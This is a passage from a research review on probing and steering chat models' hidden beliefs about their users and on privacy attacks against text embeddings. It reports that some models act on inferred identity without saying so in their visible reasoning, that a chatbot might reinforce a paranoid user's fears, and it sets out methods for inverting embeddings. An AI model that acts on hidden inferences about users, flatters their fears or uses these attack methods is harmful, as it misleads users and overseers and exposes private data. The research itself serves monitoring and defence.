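| Men | 60.6% → 71.9% | 0.3% → 10.9% | 1.5% → 10.5% |

Stereotypes affect the probe readings strongly for Gemma, moderately for Llama and very little for OLMo. When the simulated user asked outright, the models almost never named the stereotyped group, so a real user might not find out about such a reading by asking.

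Gemma's probes assigned a gender to nearly every user in the neutral conversations, even though these users had talked only about things like bread and films. The age probes classified the user as a child in all of Gemma's neutral conversations and 90% of Llama's, though nothing in those conversations suggests a child. The probes were trained only on introductions, so they may have misclassified users in longer conversations. The increases in the table are more trustworthy than the absolute levels, because any such error should affect both kinds of conversation.

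The opposite problem appeared when users stated an identity and then talked about neutral things. OLMo kept the information, but the probe could no longer read it. The gender probe's accuracy fell from 100% after the introduction to 44% after six questions. Neplenbroek and colleagues also checked which gender OLMo gave the highest probability as the next words after "I think the gender of this user is", and the stated gender still came first in 90% of conversations. This test is easier because the model can't answer "no information", but guessing among the three genders in the study would give only 33%.

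In the last set of conversations, the user stated one identity and then mentioned six items associated with another. The next table shows how often the probes predicted each identity at the end of the conversation.

| Stated identity, then items associated with | Gemma: stated | Gemma: stereotyped | Llama: stated | Llama: stereotyped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, then men | 69.0% | 29.4% | 55.0% | 38.6% |
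| Man, then women | 55.8% | 41.4% | 60.6% | 28.6% |
| Black, then Hispanic people | 23.9% | 74.2% | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| White, then Asian people | 32.0% | 68.0% | 43.1% | 54.2% |

The effect depends heavily on the model. If a user says he is Black and then asks about foods and hobbies associated with Hispanic people, Gemma's probes usually classify him as Hispanic, while Llama's hardly ever do. The effect on Llama's probes is stronger for gender. Llama's bottom-right figure warrants some caution, because its probes also classified 25% of self-described white users as Asian when those users had talked only about neutral items.

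Six stereotyped items in a row are a stronger cue than most real conversations would give, but the experiment shows that a plain statement of identity doesn't always determine a probe's later readings. This could affect anyone who relies on a probe to monitor what a chatbot has inferred, because a reading that changes partway through a conversation may reflect a change in either the model's estimate or the probe's accuracy.

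### From template sentences to natural conversations

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes trained on users' explicit statements about themselves also work on natural conversations. They made the training set by putting such a statement before an ordinary request, as in "Hi! I don't have much money," followed by a question about tax returns. They covered five demographic attributes, including gender and income, and eight others, including the user's trust in AI, emotional state and intentions.

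The natural test set had no declarations to use as labels, so the researchers used the model's own answers about each user. They showed the model a conversation, asked it multiple-choice questions such as which intent the user most likely had, and recorded the probability it gave each answer. An option's position can affect the probability a language model gives it, so they rotated the options and averaged each answer's probabilities. The answer with the highest average became the label.

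They scored the probes with macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms for each possible answer, then averages the results so that rare answers count as much as common ones. Plain accuracy would be misleading because Llama-3.1-8B classified 94% of users as university-educated. Random guessing gives a macro-F1 of about 0.34.

| Model | Trained and tested on statements | Trained on statements, tested on natural conversations | Trained and tested on beliefs in natural conversations |
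|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

A probe that is nearly perfect on explicit statements is thus only slightly better than guessing on natural conversations. The near-perfect scores were also easy to get, because the probes had already seen every test declaration in training. Holmov and colleagues used four fixed phrasings for each answer and tested the probes on new requests with the same phrasings.

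Unreliable labels may contribute to the low scores, but they can't account for most of the gap, because the probes in the last column reached about 0.70 on the same labels. The labels may be unreliable because a model's answers depend somewhat on how the question is laid out. A typical layout agreed with the majority answer 72–78% of the time.

Alternatively, the probes may predict one answer too often when a conversation differs from their training data. That would lower macro-F1 but not AUC, which depends only on how a probe ranks conversations. The statement-trained probes had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.66 on natural conversations, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Some of what they learned therefore carries over, but they also rank conversations poorly. Holmov and colleagues conclude that declarations can produce representations quite different from those in natural conversation.

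The comparison favours the probes in the last column, which were trained on the same kinds of conversation and label as the test. The term "natural" is also loose, since the data includes about 31,000 adversarial prompts from a safety dataset as well as about 27,000 conversations from WildChat. The scores are averages over all 13 attributes, so they don't measure how well a gender probe transfers.

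These results are compatible with the high scores for names, because Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested their probes on single template sentences, each with one strong cue. A real conversation about a spreadsheet formula may contain only weak cues spread over many messages, and the hidden state also has to represent much else. So the high scores on template sentences shouldn't be taken as estimates of how well a probe would work on actual users.

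The model can also represent users incorrectly. When Holmov and colleagues averaged each model's representations of all users and decoded the result, they got a middle-income European man with no interest in politics. If the model represents a woman in Nairobi as a European man, this test counts a probe that predicts a European man as fully correct.

### Readers that describe hidden states in words

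A linear probe detects only the attribute it was trained to detect, so probes for age and gender won't show that a model represents a user as lying or lonely. Some recent methods therefore train a language model to describe hidden states in ordinary text.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed one such method at Anthropic. They take two copies of the model under study. One receives a hidden state h and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and produces ĥ, an attempt to rebuild the original numbers. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average of

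‖h − ĥ‖²

so a good description is one that contains enough information to recover the hidden state. The rebuilt states accounted for 60–80% of the variance in the originals. This method needs no labels for user attributes, and the descriptions still mention traits such as a user's gender or occupation when the context implies them.

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages written entirely in English. In one such conversation, the researchers' descriptions kept referring to Russian, even before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The model seemed to treat the user as a native Russian speaker on very thin evidence, which probes for age, gender and income would have missed. The researchers found a likely cause in the training data, which included prompts translated into English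 with replies left in the original language.

However, the descriptions contain many false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more often correct than specific claims, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. If a description calls a user "a nurse from Ohio in her forties", the medical theme might be right and the rest invented. The researchers could check claims about the text against the text itself, but claims about what the model believes are harder to check. They also note that a language model given the full input would probably do well on most of their tests, so the scores aren't evidence that the hidden states reveal more than the conversation would.

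In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation Transluce built datasets specifically for identifying a model's beliefs about its user, and trained decoders to extract those beliefs from hidden states. Their motivating example is a chatbot that infers that a user is paranoid and then reinforces unfounded fears. The decoders did better than asking the model directly, and they worked in new contexts.

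Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a decoder like this has limited training data because it has to learn from cases where researchers already know what the hidden state should contain. According to Holmov and colleagues, Choi and colleagues used synthetic data. Holmov and colleagues didn't compare their own probes with this kind of decoder because, they say, it needs training from scratch for each new model. For a known question with a fixed set of answers, a linear probe takes less compute, and anyone with labelled data can measure its error rate. Text descriptions are more useful for finding out which questions to ask.

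### Real people with known attributes

Chen and colleagues tested their probes on real people. Nineteen volunteers asked the chatbot for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. The researchers asked them for their age, gender and education, but not their socioeconomic status. After six turns of conversation, the probes' predictions matched the volunteers' answers 78% of the time, averaged over the three attributes. Several volunteers were surprised that the chatbot could work out so much.

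But the volunteers were very similar. All 19 had at least a college degree, at least 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women. Guessing "adult, college-educated, female" for everyone would have been right about education every time, about age at least 89% of the time and about gender 58% of the time. That averages at least 82%, compared with 78% for the probes. The comparison is a little unfair, because the guesser would have to know in advance who took part, while the system started each conversation with every attribute marked "unknown". The probes' readings also became more accurate as people wrote more. Still, 78% accuracy in this group isn't evidence that the probes can tell real users apart.

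The readings were also right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%), averaged over all turns. The volunteers all fell into the same education category and nearly all into the same age category, so differences in the gender readings are a likely cause. If they explain the whole gap, the probes were right about men's gender about 35 percentage points more often than about women's. There were eight men and 11 women, so chance could have contributed substantially to the gap. One man complained that the chatbot took him for a woman and kept suggesting dresses. His gender reading was wrong but matched how the model was treating him, and the researchers saw several such cases.

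There is good evidence that chat models' hidden states encode what users say about themselves, and that names, jobs and interests shift these states in stereotyped directions. It is still largely unknown how often a probe can recover a real person's age, gender or income when they haven't stated it. A useful test would use ordinary conversations from people who have separately reported these attributes, and would compare the probe with a text baseline and with always guessing the most common answer. It would also need far more than 19 people. If the probe scored 80% and the text baseline 75%, the test would need about 550 people for the difference to be twice its standard error, treating the two scores as independent.

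## Whether models use what a probe can read

A probe may read a user's gender correctly from a chat model whose answers never depend on gender. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. The first is 1 if the model has inferred that the user is a woman and −1 if a man. The second measures how much the user likes action films. If later layers use only the second number to recommend a film, changing the first from 1 to −1 won't change the recommendation, even though a probe can read gender perfectly from it.

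Real models are likely to carry information that a particular answer doesn't need. Training rewards good predictions across all kinds of text, so a hidden state has to be useful for many possible continuations. A user's gender helps predict "he" or "she" in a story about that user, but it doesn't help with a spreadsheet formula.

A model that seems to ignore a user's attribute in one kind of answer may still use it in another. Neplenbroek and colleagues found this in conversations where mentions of stereotyped foods and hobbies had shifted their probes' readings. The models almost never named the stereotyped group when asked directly. But after a conversation full of items associated with Asian people, Llama included Korean street food and K-pop when asked for a story about a festival "from my culture".

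### Four tests and their controls

Researchers have four main ways to test whether a model uses what a probe can read.

| Test | What a positive result shows | What a negative result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation: compare internal readings with outputs across users | The reading predicts the output, but both may simply follow from the same words | The model may use the attribute for other requests |
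| Removal: delete one direction from the hidden states | The output depended on something along that direction | The model may hold the same information elsewhere |
| Steering: push the hidden states along the direction | Later layers respond to such a push, though real users may never cause one | The direction may be wrong for steering, or the push too weak |
| Swap: insert the hidden state from another user's conversation | The difference between two states that really occur is enough to change the output | The information may reach the output through other tokens or layers |

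Each test generally gives stronger evidence than the one above it. Removal only has to make an answer less typical of a group, which general damage to the model could also do. Steering has to produce a particular new answer. A swap also has the advantage of inserting a state that the model produces on its own.

Any large enough change to the hidden states will alter some answers, so researchers need to compare pushes along the gender direction with pushes of the same size in random directions. Llama 3.1 8B uses 4,096 numbers per token, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 1/64. A random push of length 8 therefore moves the state by only about 0.13 along the gender direction. If random pushes change the answers as much as pushes along the gender direction do, the changes come from general disturbance of the hidden states. Holmov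 and colleagues found that random pushes changed 27% of Qwen3-8B's answers to multiple-choice questions about the user.

As a control, researchers should steer along a direction for an unrelated attribute as well as along random directions, because hidden states may hardly vary along random directions and changes along them may have little effect on later layers. If steering towards "high income" changes a model's hairstyle advice as much as steering towards "woman" does, the second result isn't good evidence that the model uses gender.

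### Changing the user and comparing the answers

The simplest experiments give a model different information about the user and compare its answers. They can show that the answers depend on this information, but not which hidden states are responsible.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested career advice by putting a fact about the user, such as a sport, in the system prompt (the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation), as if the chatbot had remembered it from an earlier chat. They chose the sports using their probes' gender readings. The user then asked which of two jobs, one stereotypically male and one stereotypically female, would suit them. The researchers used 200 pairs of jobs and repeated each question five times.

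GPT-5 reportedly recommended the male-stereotyped job in 82.7% of cases when the sport was associated with men, and in 62.5% when it was associated with women. But it refused over 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman", and asked for more context instead. A fairness check that used only requests with an explicitly stated gender would have missed this difference.

The size of that difference is uncertain, because the paper's methods section describes the measure as the share of recommendations that fit the stereotype. If that description is right, 62.5% of the recommendations for users with female-associated sports were female-stereotyped jobs, and the gap in male-stereotyped jobs was 45 percentage points instead of 20. The GPT-OSS results make this reading plausible. When users stated their gender, the figures were 68.1% for men and 61.8% for women, and if both measured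 male-stereotyped jobs, they would show little stereotyping.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti interpret the result as GPT-5 inferring gender from the sport and acting on it. But they did not probe GPT-5's hidden states, so their interpretation rests on GPT-5's answers and on probes of other models. GPT-5 could instead have linked the sports to the jobs directly, for instance by recommending physical work to a boxer. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti acknowledge that their findings don't establish a causal link from training data through internal representations to outputs.

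In a second experiment, the researchers gave GPT-OSS only a first name and asked it to suggest a sport. It suggested dance, hip-hop and zumba twice as often for female-sounding names, and jiu-jitsu, taekwondo and powerlifting more than twice as often for male-sounding ones. This result is harder to explain without gender than the first, because names like Connor and Amy have no other obvious connection with these sports. However, the test used only ten names.

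Models can also respond to a particular person. In a study that Transluce published in August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models 280 user identities through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which includes the user's account email address in the text the model reads. The identities were split equally among well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and members of the general US population. The tasks were unrelated to the user's identity. In one, Claude chose an action in an ethical dilemma and estimated how likely it would be to follow through.

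On average, Claude's estimate was 1.4 percentage points lower for the well-known AI people than for the general population. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, it was 5.0 points lower, nearly eight times the standard deviation among the general-population identities. Invented people with the same employers shifted the answers in the same direction but by less, so the employer explains only part of the effect. Of 24 models from six families, 22 were less confident with Askell than with ordinary users, and the drop was statistically significant for 16.

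Claude's visible reasoning mentioned a recognisable user in less than 1% of trials, so reading it would rarely have revealed the effect. Zhong and colleagues' controls show that the models use information about who is asking, but don't establish whether they recall facts about each person or use a more general representation of AI safety researchers.

### Correlating and removing an internal signal

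To connect such changes to hidden states, researchers need a model whose internals they can read and alter. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) does this with five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o wrote 50 sets of matched conversations. In one version, each of the user's five messages contained a cue associated with a group, such as a Kwanzaa celebration or playground games, and in the other, neutral phrases replaced the cues. Every conversation ended with a request for five films.

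GPT-4o then judged which films were associated with a particular group. A human annotator agreed with 93% of its labels for race, 83% for gender and 63% for age. Cues associated with Black people and with children changed the recommendations of all five models, while cues associated with White people had no significant effect on any of them.

For each pair of conversations, Yan and colleagues compared the hidden states at the last token of the film request:

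s = ‖h_cued − h_neutral‖ / ‖h_request‖

The quantity s is the distance between the two hidden states divided by the length of the hidden state when the model reads the request alone. Dividing by this length makes different layers comparable. Across the 50 pairs, a larger s tended to go with a larger change in the films' plots. The correlation reached 0.87 for Asian-associated cues in Llama, but it was never above 0.34 for White-associated cues.

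This is weak evidence that the models use an inferred race, because s measures the whole difference between two hidden states, whatever caused it. A conversation about cooking and one about car repairs would also produce different hidden states and probably different film recommendations.

The removal experiment was more specific. The researchers averaged the differences between cued and neutral hidden states to find a direction for each attribute, v, with length 1. They then changed the hidden states while the model was answering:

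h′ = h − α (v · h) v

Setting α = 1 deletes the part of h that lies along v. If v · h is 2, it becomes 0. With α = 5, it becomes 2 − 5 × 2 = −8, far on the opposite side. The most prominent results use α = 5, so they are closer to steering in reverse than to removal.

At this strength, the share of Qwen3-8B's recommended films that GPT-4o had linked to a racial group fell by 0.128 in conversations with both race and age cues, or about two-thirds of a film in a list of five. A random direction changed the share by only 0.001. The effect grew with α, so simply deleting the direction had a smaller effect. The random direction was a weak control, because the formula changes only a hidden state's component along the chosen direction, and that component is usually small for a random direction.

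The researchers could run a better control because these conversations contained cues for two attributes. If a direction is specific to gender, weakening it should not change race-related recommendations. They ran 18 such tests on three models. Content linked to the targeted attribute fell significantly in seven, and in three of those the other attribute's content stayed about the same. In the clearest case, Mistral's share of gender-linked films fell by 0.169 while its share of race-linked films rose by only 0.004. These figures somewhat overstate the effect, because each test used whichever strength reduced the targeted content most.

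Even the clearest case doesn't prove that the model inferred who the user was. After a conversation about Kwanzaa, a model might recommend films about Black families because they fit the topic, and it might do the same if the user were planning a party for a friend. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't distinguish matching the topic from inferring the user's identity, and they don't claim that the models first infer an identity.

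The results also suggest that a stronger internal signal needn't have a proportionally stronger effect. When a conversation contained both race and gender cues, the change in Llama's hidden state was roughly 0.84 times the change from one set of cues plus 0.80 times the change from the other, though this sum left a good deal of the change unexplained. Across the models and pairs of attributes, the change in the films was 28–38% smaller than the sum of the two separate changes. A monitor that adds up probe readings could therefore overestimate how much a model is adapting to its user.

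Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for user inferences at a finer scale, in individual neurons. A neuron here is one of the numbers that a layer computes before adding its result to the hidden state. Instead of removing neurons one at a time, they estimated each neuron's contribution to an output:

contribution = neuron's value × change in the output's score per unit of that value

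If a neuron's value is 2 and increasing it by 1 would raise the score for "Male" by 0.3, the neuron's contribution is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. This estimates how far the score would fall if the researchers set the neuron to zero.

In a test of Llama 3.1 8B, a user mentioned something such as lifting heavy weights, then asked for a made-up Wikipedia summary box about themselves. The researchers started the answer with "gender =" and traced the next word back through the model. One neuron's contributions perfectly separated the male examples from the rest, averaging 5.2% of the output's score in male examples and 1.0% in the others.

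This neuron sits in a late layer, so it may mainly help to produce the word "Male" after earlier layers have computed a gender. The researchers report only estimated contributions for this task, although they steered neurons in a separate experiment on state capitals. Arora and colleagues also note that the model doesn't store its inferences about the user at a fixed token position. A probe that reads only one position could miss them.

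### Steering with a probe's weights

A probe's weights form a direction, so researchers can try adding them to the hidden states. Chen and colleagues did this in LLaMa2Chat-13B with

h′ = h + N v

where v comes from a probe and N sets the strength. They used N = 8 in ten layers and repeated the push for every word of the answer. For each attribute they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated two answers to each question, steering towards opposite groups, and asked GPT-4 which answer belonged to which group. General disturbance alone wouldn't help GPT-4 match them, so guessing would be right half the time.

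GPT-4 matched the answers correctly for 117 of 120 questions when they were steered with the control probes, but for only 105 with the reading probes, even though the reading probes had been slightly more accurate at predicting the attributes. Chen and colleagues suggest that the control probes steer better because they were trained on states in which the model was about to handle many different requests, while the reading probes were trained on states in which it was about to name an attribute. The most accurate probe may therefore not be the best one for testing whether a model uses an attribute.

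Bouchaud and Ramaciotti steered the open models they had probed and asked them to guess facts about the user. As they steered further along the race direction, the models' guesses about where the user's parents came from moved steadily between Nigeria and France. Steering along the gender direction changed whether the models guessed the user was called Luna or Max, and steering along the class direction affected guesses about the user's neighbourhood. These tests show whether a direction affects a model's guesses about a user, but not whether it affects ordinary advice, such as the career recommendations.

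Neplenbroek and colleagues tried to correct models by steering them when a user's interests conflicted with a stated identity. They added the probe's weights for the stated group, then checked which group the models ranked as most probable. The stated group ranked first in more than 77% of conversations, and for many groups in all of them. The models also mentioned this group more often when answering users' questions. When the steering was too strong, however, the models answered with only the group's name.

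Steering was much less successful for users who hadn't stated an identity. The researchers pushed the hidden states towards the probe's "no information" category to try to cancel the stereotype, but answers to indirect questions, such as requests for recommendations or stories, generally mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. The probe had learned this category from introductions that stated no identity, so steering towards it may do little to undo a guess based on someone's hobbies. The model may still be using the stereotype, since the failure shows only that steering in this direction didn't cancel it.

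### Belief self-distillation

A direction that reads an attribute well may steer it poorly, so Holmov and colleagues trained separate maps for reading and writing. They call the method belief self-distillation. "Distillation" usually means training one model to imitate another, but here both are frozen copies of the same model. For each conversation, the method works as follows:

1. The model reads the conversation and answers multiple-choice questions about the user. The probabilities it gives to the answers, b, are the beliefs to reproduce.
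2. One copy, the teacher, reads the conversation without the questions. The researchers take its hidden state h at the last token of one layer.
3. A read map A, which is a table of learned weights, compresses this state into a user vector of 128 numbers, v = A h.
4. The other copy, the student, receives a question about the user but never sees the conversation. A write map B converts the user vector back to full size and adds it to the student's hidden state, h′ = h_student + B v.
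5. Training adjusts only A and B, so that the student's answer probabilities, b̂, move closer to b.

The training loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D = Σ b ln(b / b̂)

Suppose the model assigns probability 0.7 to a user being a woman and 0.3 to the user being a man, and the student assigns 0.5 to each. Then D = 0.7 ln(1.4) + 0.3 ln(0.6), or about 0.08. D is zero when the student's probabilities match the model's. Since the student isn't given the conversation, all its information about this particular user must come from the 128 numbers.

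The compressed vectors kept most of what linear probes could read. In Llama, for instance, the probes' macro-F1 was 0.67 on user vectors and 0.70 on full hidden states 32 times as long.

To steer a belief, the researchers subtracted the average user vector for one group from the average for another, such as women minus men. They rescaled the difference to a standard length, converted it with B and added it to the model's hidden state. They tested 86 such pairs with 50 examples each, and counted how often the model's answer about the user flipped. In Llama, the results were:

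| What the researchers added | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| Difference between user vectors, converted with B | 78% |
| Difference between ordinary hidden states | 21% |
| Random vector | 13% |

The learned write map, B, also matters. With the same difference between user vectors, it did better than a random map for 85 of the 86 pairs in Llama, 71 in OLMo and 62 in Qwen. Its advantage over ordinary steering was also smaller in OLMo and Qwen than in Llama.

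The 78% figure slightly overstates how well the method works, because the test uses the same kind of multiple-choice questions as the maps' training. The difference between ordinary hidden states was computed without such training. In some open-ended writing examples, steering also changed a story's main character or a film recommendation, but the flip rates don't measure how often this happens.

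Steering one attribute also flipped an average of 37% of answers about the 12 other attributes, compared with 13% for random vectors in the main test. This isn't surprising, because the average user vectors for two groups differ in everything that tends to separate those groups in the data. If a model more often takes users to be university-educated when it takes them to be rich, steering towards "rich" will probably make "university-educated" more likely too. Some of these additional changes may reflect associations that the model uses in ordinary conversation. Even so, if steering income changes a travel recommendation, the change can't be attributed to income alone.

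The method also worked across models to some extent. Holmov and colleagues found a rotation that aligned one model's user vectors with another's and used it to transfer vectors between them. When the two models had made different inferences about a user, the transferred vector changed the second model's inference to match the first's in 53–54% of cases, compared with 30% for a random rotation. They also found that a model's inference about a user's intentions affects whether it refuses a request.

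### Effects that may exist only under steering

Steering may create an effect that never occurs in normal operation. In the earlier example of a hidden state with two numbers, the second number, which controls the film recommendation, might be 0 for every user. A probe with weights (1, 1) would then read gender perfectly, giving 1 for women, at (1, 0), and −1 for men, at (−1, 0). Pushing the hidden state along (1, 1) would change the recommendation, because it raises the second number. Yet gender never affects a recommendation in this model, because the second number is the same for women and men.

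Removal gives the wrong answer here as well. Deleting the part along (1, 1) turns (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5) and (−1, 0) into (−0.5, 0.5). The second number now differs between women and men, so their recommendations may differ when they didn't before. A full swap, which replaces (1, 0) with (−1, 0), avoids this mistake because it leaves the second number at 0 and the recommendation unchanged.

This objection applies particularly to belief self-distillation because A and B are separate. In the example, A could read the first number while B wrote to the second, and training would reward this if it made the student's answers match. The high flip rate therefore shows that researchers can write a belief into the model, but not that the model normally stores its own belief there.

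Steering can also give misleading results if it moves the hidden states further than a real conversation would. When Chen and colleagues asked LLaMa2Chat about transport to Hawaii, its answer included both direct and connecting flights. After they steered the model towards a user of low socioeconomic status, its answer was that there were no direct flights. The steering may have been too strong, in which case a real user who seemed poor might never get that answer. Researchers could check this by measuring how far real conversations move the hidden states in the same direction, and limiting the steering to that range.

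Steering still provides some evidence despite this objection. Names and remembered sports change models' answers without anyone altering the hidden states, so the user's apparent identity certainly has some effect in normal use. If steering changes answers in the same direction, the probed directions are more likely to be involved. Steering is much less reliable for estimating the size of the effect on real users, or as evidence for a surprising answer that appears only under steering.

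Swaps are less vulnerable because the inserted state comes from a real run of the model. Yan and colleagues used them to choose which layers to study. They ran a model on the neutral conversation, but replaced the last token's hidden state at one layer with the state from the cued conversation. They then measured how much of the gap between the neutral and cued next-word probabilities the swap closed. If the distance from the cued probabilities was 0.20 before the swap and 0.05 after, the swap closed 75% of the gap.

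A high score from swapping hidden states between conversations isn't always informative. A model computes its next word from the last token's final hidden state, so a swap near the last layer should work for any two conversations. Success in an earlier layer is better evidence that the model uses the inserted information, because the remaining layers still have to turn it into an answer.

A swap also replaces everything in the state. The Pencil Code experiment that gave students a "strong student" vector had this problem, as did the swaps between passages by different authors. Matched conversations reduce it, since the two users differ only in the cues. Conversations that were identical except for a first name would reduce it further, because the names Connor and Amy don't introduce a topic as Kwanzaa does. They may still suggest age, class and ethnicity as well as gender.

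## Who could recover the information, and from what

Whether recoverable information threatens a user's privacy depends on what other people can access. The messaging service that deleted a user's messages still has her embeddings, and a thief might steal them. A stranger who deals with her AI assistant sees only the assistant's answers. These parties could try to learn different things. Attribute inference means predicting a property of hers, such as her age, and reconstruction means recovering the words she wrote. Re-identification means linking the data to her name or to another of her accounts. Someone might also try to learn whether a company trained a model on her data, because that fact can itself be sensitive.

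A probe reduces a user's privacy only if it infers information about them more accurately than the person running it could guess without the embeddings, which is the baseline that *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) recommends for attribute inference. A probe may therefore be valuable to a thief who has only the embeddings, even if it is useless to someone who already has the user's messages.

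### Holding the text

A probe adds little for anyone who can read the messages, because a language model can work from the text directly and needs no labelled examples. In 2023, Staab and colleagues showed that a language model could infer attributes such as location, income and education in one pass over a person's online posts. Yan, Liang and colleagues point out in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) that requests for such inferences look harmless, so models don't refuse them as they would a question about bomb-making.

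In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) ran the 2023 method and two newer ones on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. On 269 invented users, the 2023 method inferred 88.7% of the attributes correctly, slightly more than either newer method. They also tested the methods on real Reddit users who had displayed their age and sex next to their usernames, after removing comments that disclosed these directly. For the 143 users on whom all three methods gave a usable answer, the 2023 method was right 94.8% of the time.

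These percentages make the method look somewhat better than it is, because always guessing the more common sex would be right at least half the time, and a predicted age range counted as correct if it contained the true age. But current models are far stronger than GPT-4o, so someone using them today may well be able to infer more.

The revealing evidence was concentrated in a few comments. Khan and colleagues' method, which cites the comments behind each inference, typically cited about 3% of a Reddit user's comments. GPT-4o got 51.9% of the attributes right when it saw only the cited comments, and 7.5% when it saw the same number of random ones. (Random guessing would do better than 7.5%, so the model presumably often gave no answer.) A person who sees a handful of someone's messages may therefore learn a lot or almost nothing, depending on which messages they see.

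Text can also reveal its writer's name. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 named the writers of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews that had never been public, without being given a list of candidates.

A probe lets a company that holds the text infer information about users with less computation. Applying one to a stored embedding of 768 numbers takes 768 multiplications per user, whereas a language model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 16 billion operations for every token it reads. A platform that already stores embeddings and has the stated ages of a few thousand users could estimate everyone else's age with very little additional computation.

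### Holding stored embeddings

Someone who steals embeddings without the text has much more to gain from a probe than someone who also has the text. If the service used a publicly available encoder, the thief can embed texts by other people whose ages are public, train a probe to predict age from those embeddings, and apply it to the stolen ones. The probe will be less accurate if the two groups write differently.

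Learned user vectors, such as those for Pencil Code students, are harder to exploit because no public encoder produces them. A thief would need either to know the attributes of some people in the stolen data, or to have access to the model and fit new vectors for people with known attributes.

Keeping the encoder's name secret gives limited protection. In preliminary experiments, Beková and Alves trained a small network for each candidate encoder to compress and rebuild that encoder's embeddings. The network for the correct encoder always rebuilt the leaked embeddings most accurately. They showed this only for the candidates they tested, and the method might fail for an unusual or modified encoder. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) presents a method for inferring the encoder by using a search system through its ordinary interface.

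A thief who can turn embeddings back into text doesn't need attribute labels. Morris and colleagues introduced the best-known method, Vec2Text, in 2023. One model generates a text from a given embedding, and a second model repeatedly revises that text to bring its embedding closer to the target. Both models learn from pairs of texts and embeddings, which anyone who can use the encoder can produce from public text. In the best setting, Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis and Langerak (2025) largely reproduced the original results and recovered some passwords, but found that the method is sensitive to text length.

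Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested Vec2Text on two commercial encoders, from OpenAI and Mistral, and on GTR-base, an older open encoder. They used 800 texts of each type, each 60 to 80 characters long. The table gives the percentage of texts that Vec2Text reconstructed exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Type of text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base |
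|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| General instructions | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Paraphrases of the general instructions | 19.8 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Code snippets | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

The attacker in this test has to know which encoder produced the embeddings and be able to send it new texts. Training the two models for OpenAI's encoder took about 62 hours on five GPUs, so a small organisation could carry out the attack.

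The health-related texts are prompts containing words such as "doctor" or "symptom", not medical records. Stock phrases like "What are the symptoms of" may have made them easier to reconstruct. Elaasar and Lopes didn't test how much the method could guess without the embeddings, but guessing alone wouldn't produce an exact match for a 70-character sentence nearly half the time, so the method's success must come mostly from the embeddings.

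They also didn't measure how often the method recovered particular facts, such as the name of a disease. An attacker could learn the sensitive content of at least the 47.4% of these health prompts that the method recovered exactly, and probably more, because a near miss may also include the disease.

Short messages embedded individually are the worst case, because a thief who reconstructs one can do everything with it that someone holding the original text could. A pooled embedding, such as the average of a hundred message embeddings, is much harder to turn back into text because it isn't the embedding of any one message. But averaging preserves a person's tendencies, as it did for the simulated shoppers, so a probe may still recover that person's attributes even when no individual sentence can be recovered.

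### From film descriptions to the people who watched them

Embeddings of items such as films or books can also expose information about people. Beková and Alves studied a recommender service that shares these embeddings without naming the items. To identify the items, an outsider collects titles or descriptions from public sources, embeds them with the same encoder, and matches each shared embedding to the most similar public one. The outsider needs no labelled data about users.

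They scored the matching by mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the correct item's position in the outsider's ranking. If the correct film comes first, second and fourth in three searches, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.58. Random ranking among 5,000 items would score about 0.002. These are the results for one of the six encoders, with 5,000 items:

| What the service embedded | Films, outsider has titles | Films, outsider has descriptions | Books, outsider has titles | Books, outsider has descriptions |
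|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title and description | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Description only | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Obscured description | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

The outsider's descriptions came from a language model, not the service, so the scores of 0.71 and 0.60 don't depend on copied text. Two different summaries of the same plot have embeddings similar enough to identify the film.

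For the last row, a language model rewrote the descriptions to keep the general plot but leave out names, titles and other identifying details. This prevented most matching by film title, but a good deal of matching by description still worked. The same model also wrote the outsider's descriptions, which might make them more similar to the rewritten ones than texts from independent sources would be. On the film data, the rewritten descriptions also made the recommender's predictions of users' ratings less accurate, and its rankings agreed less well with users' real preferences.

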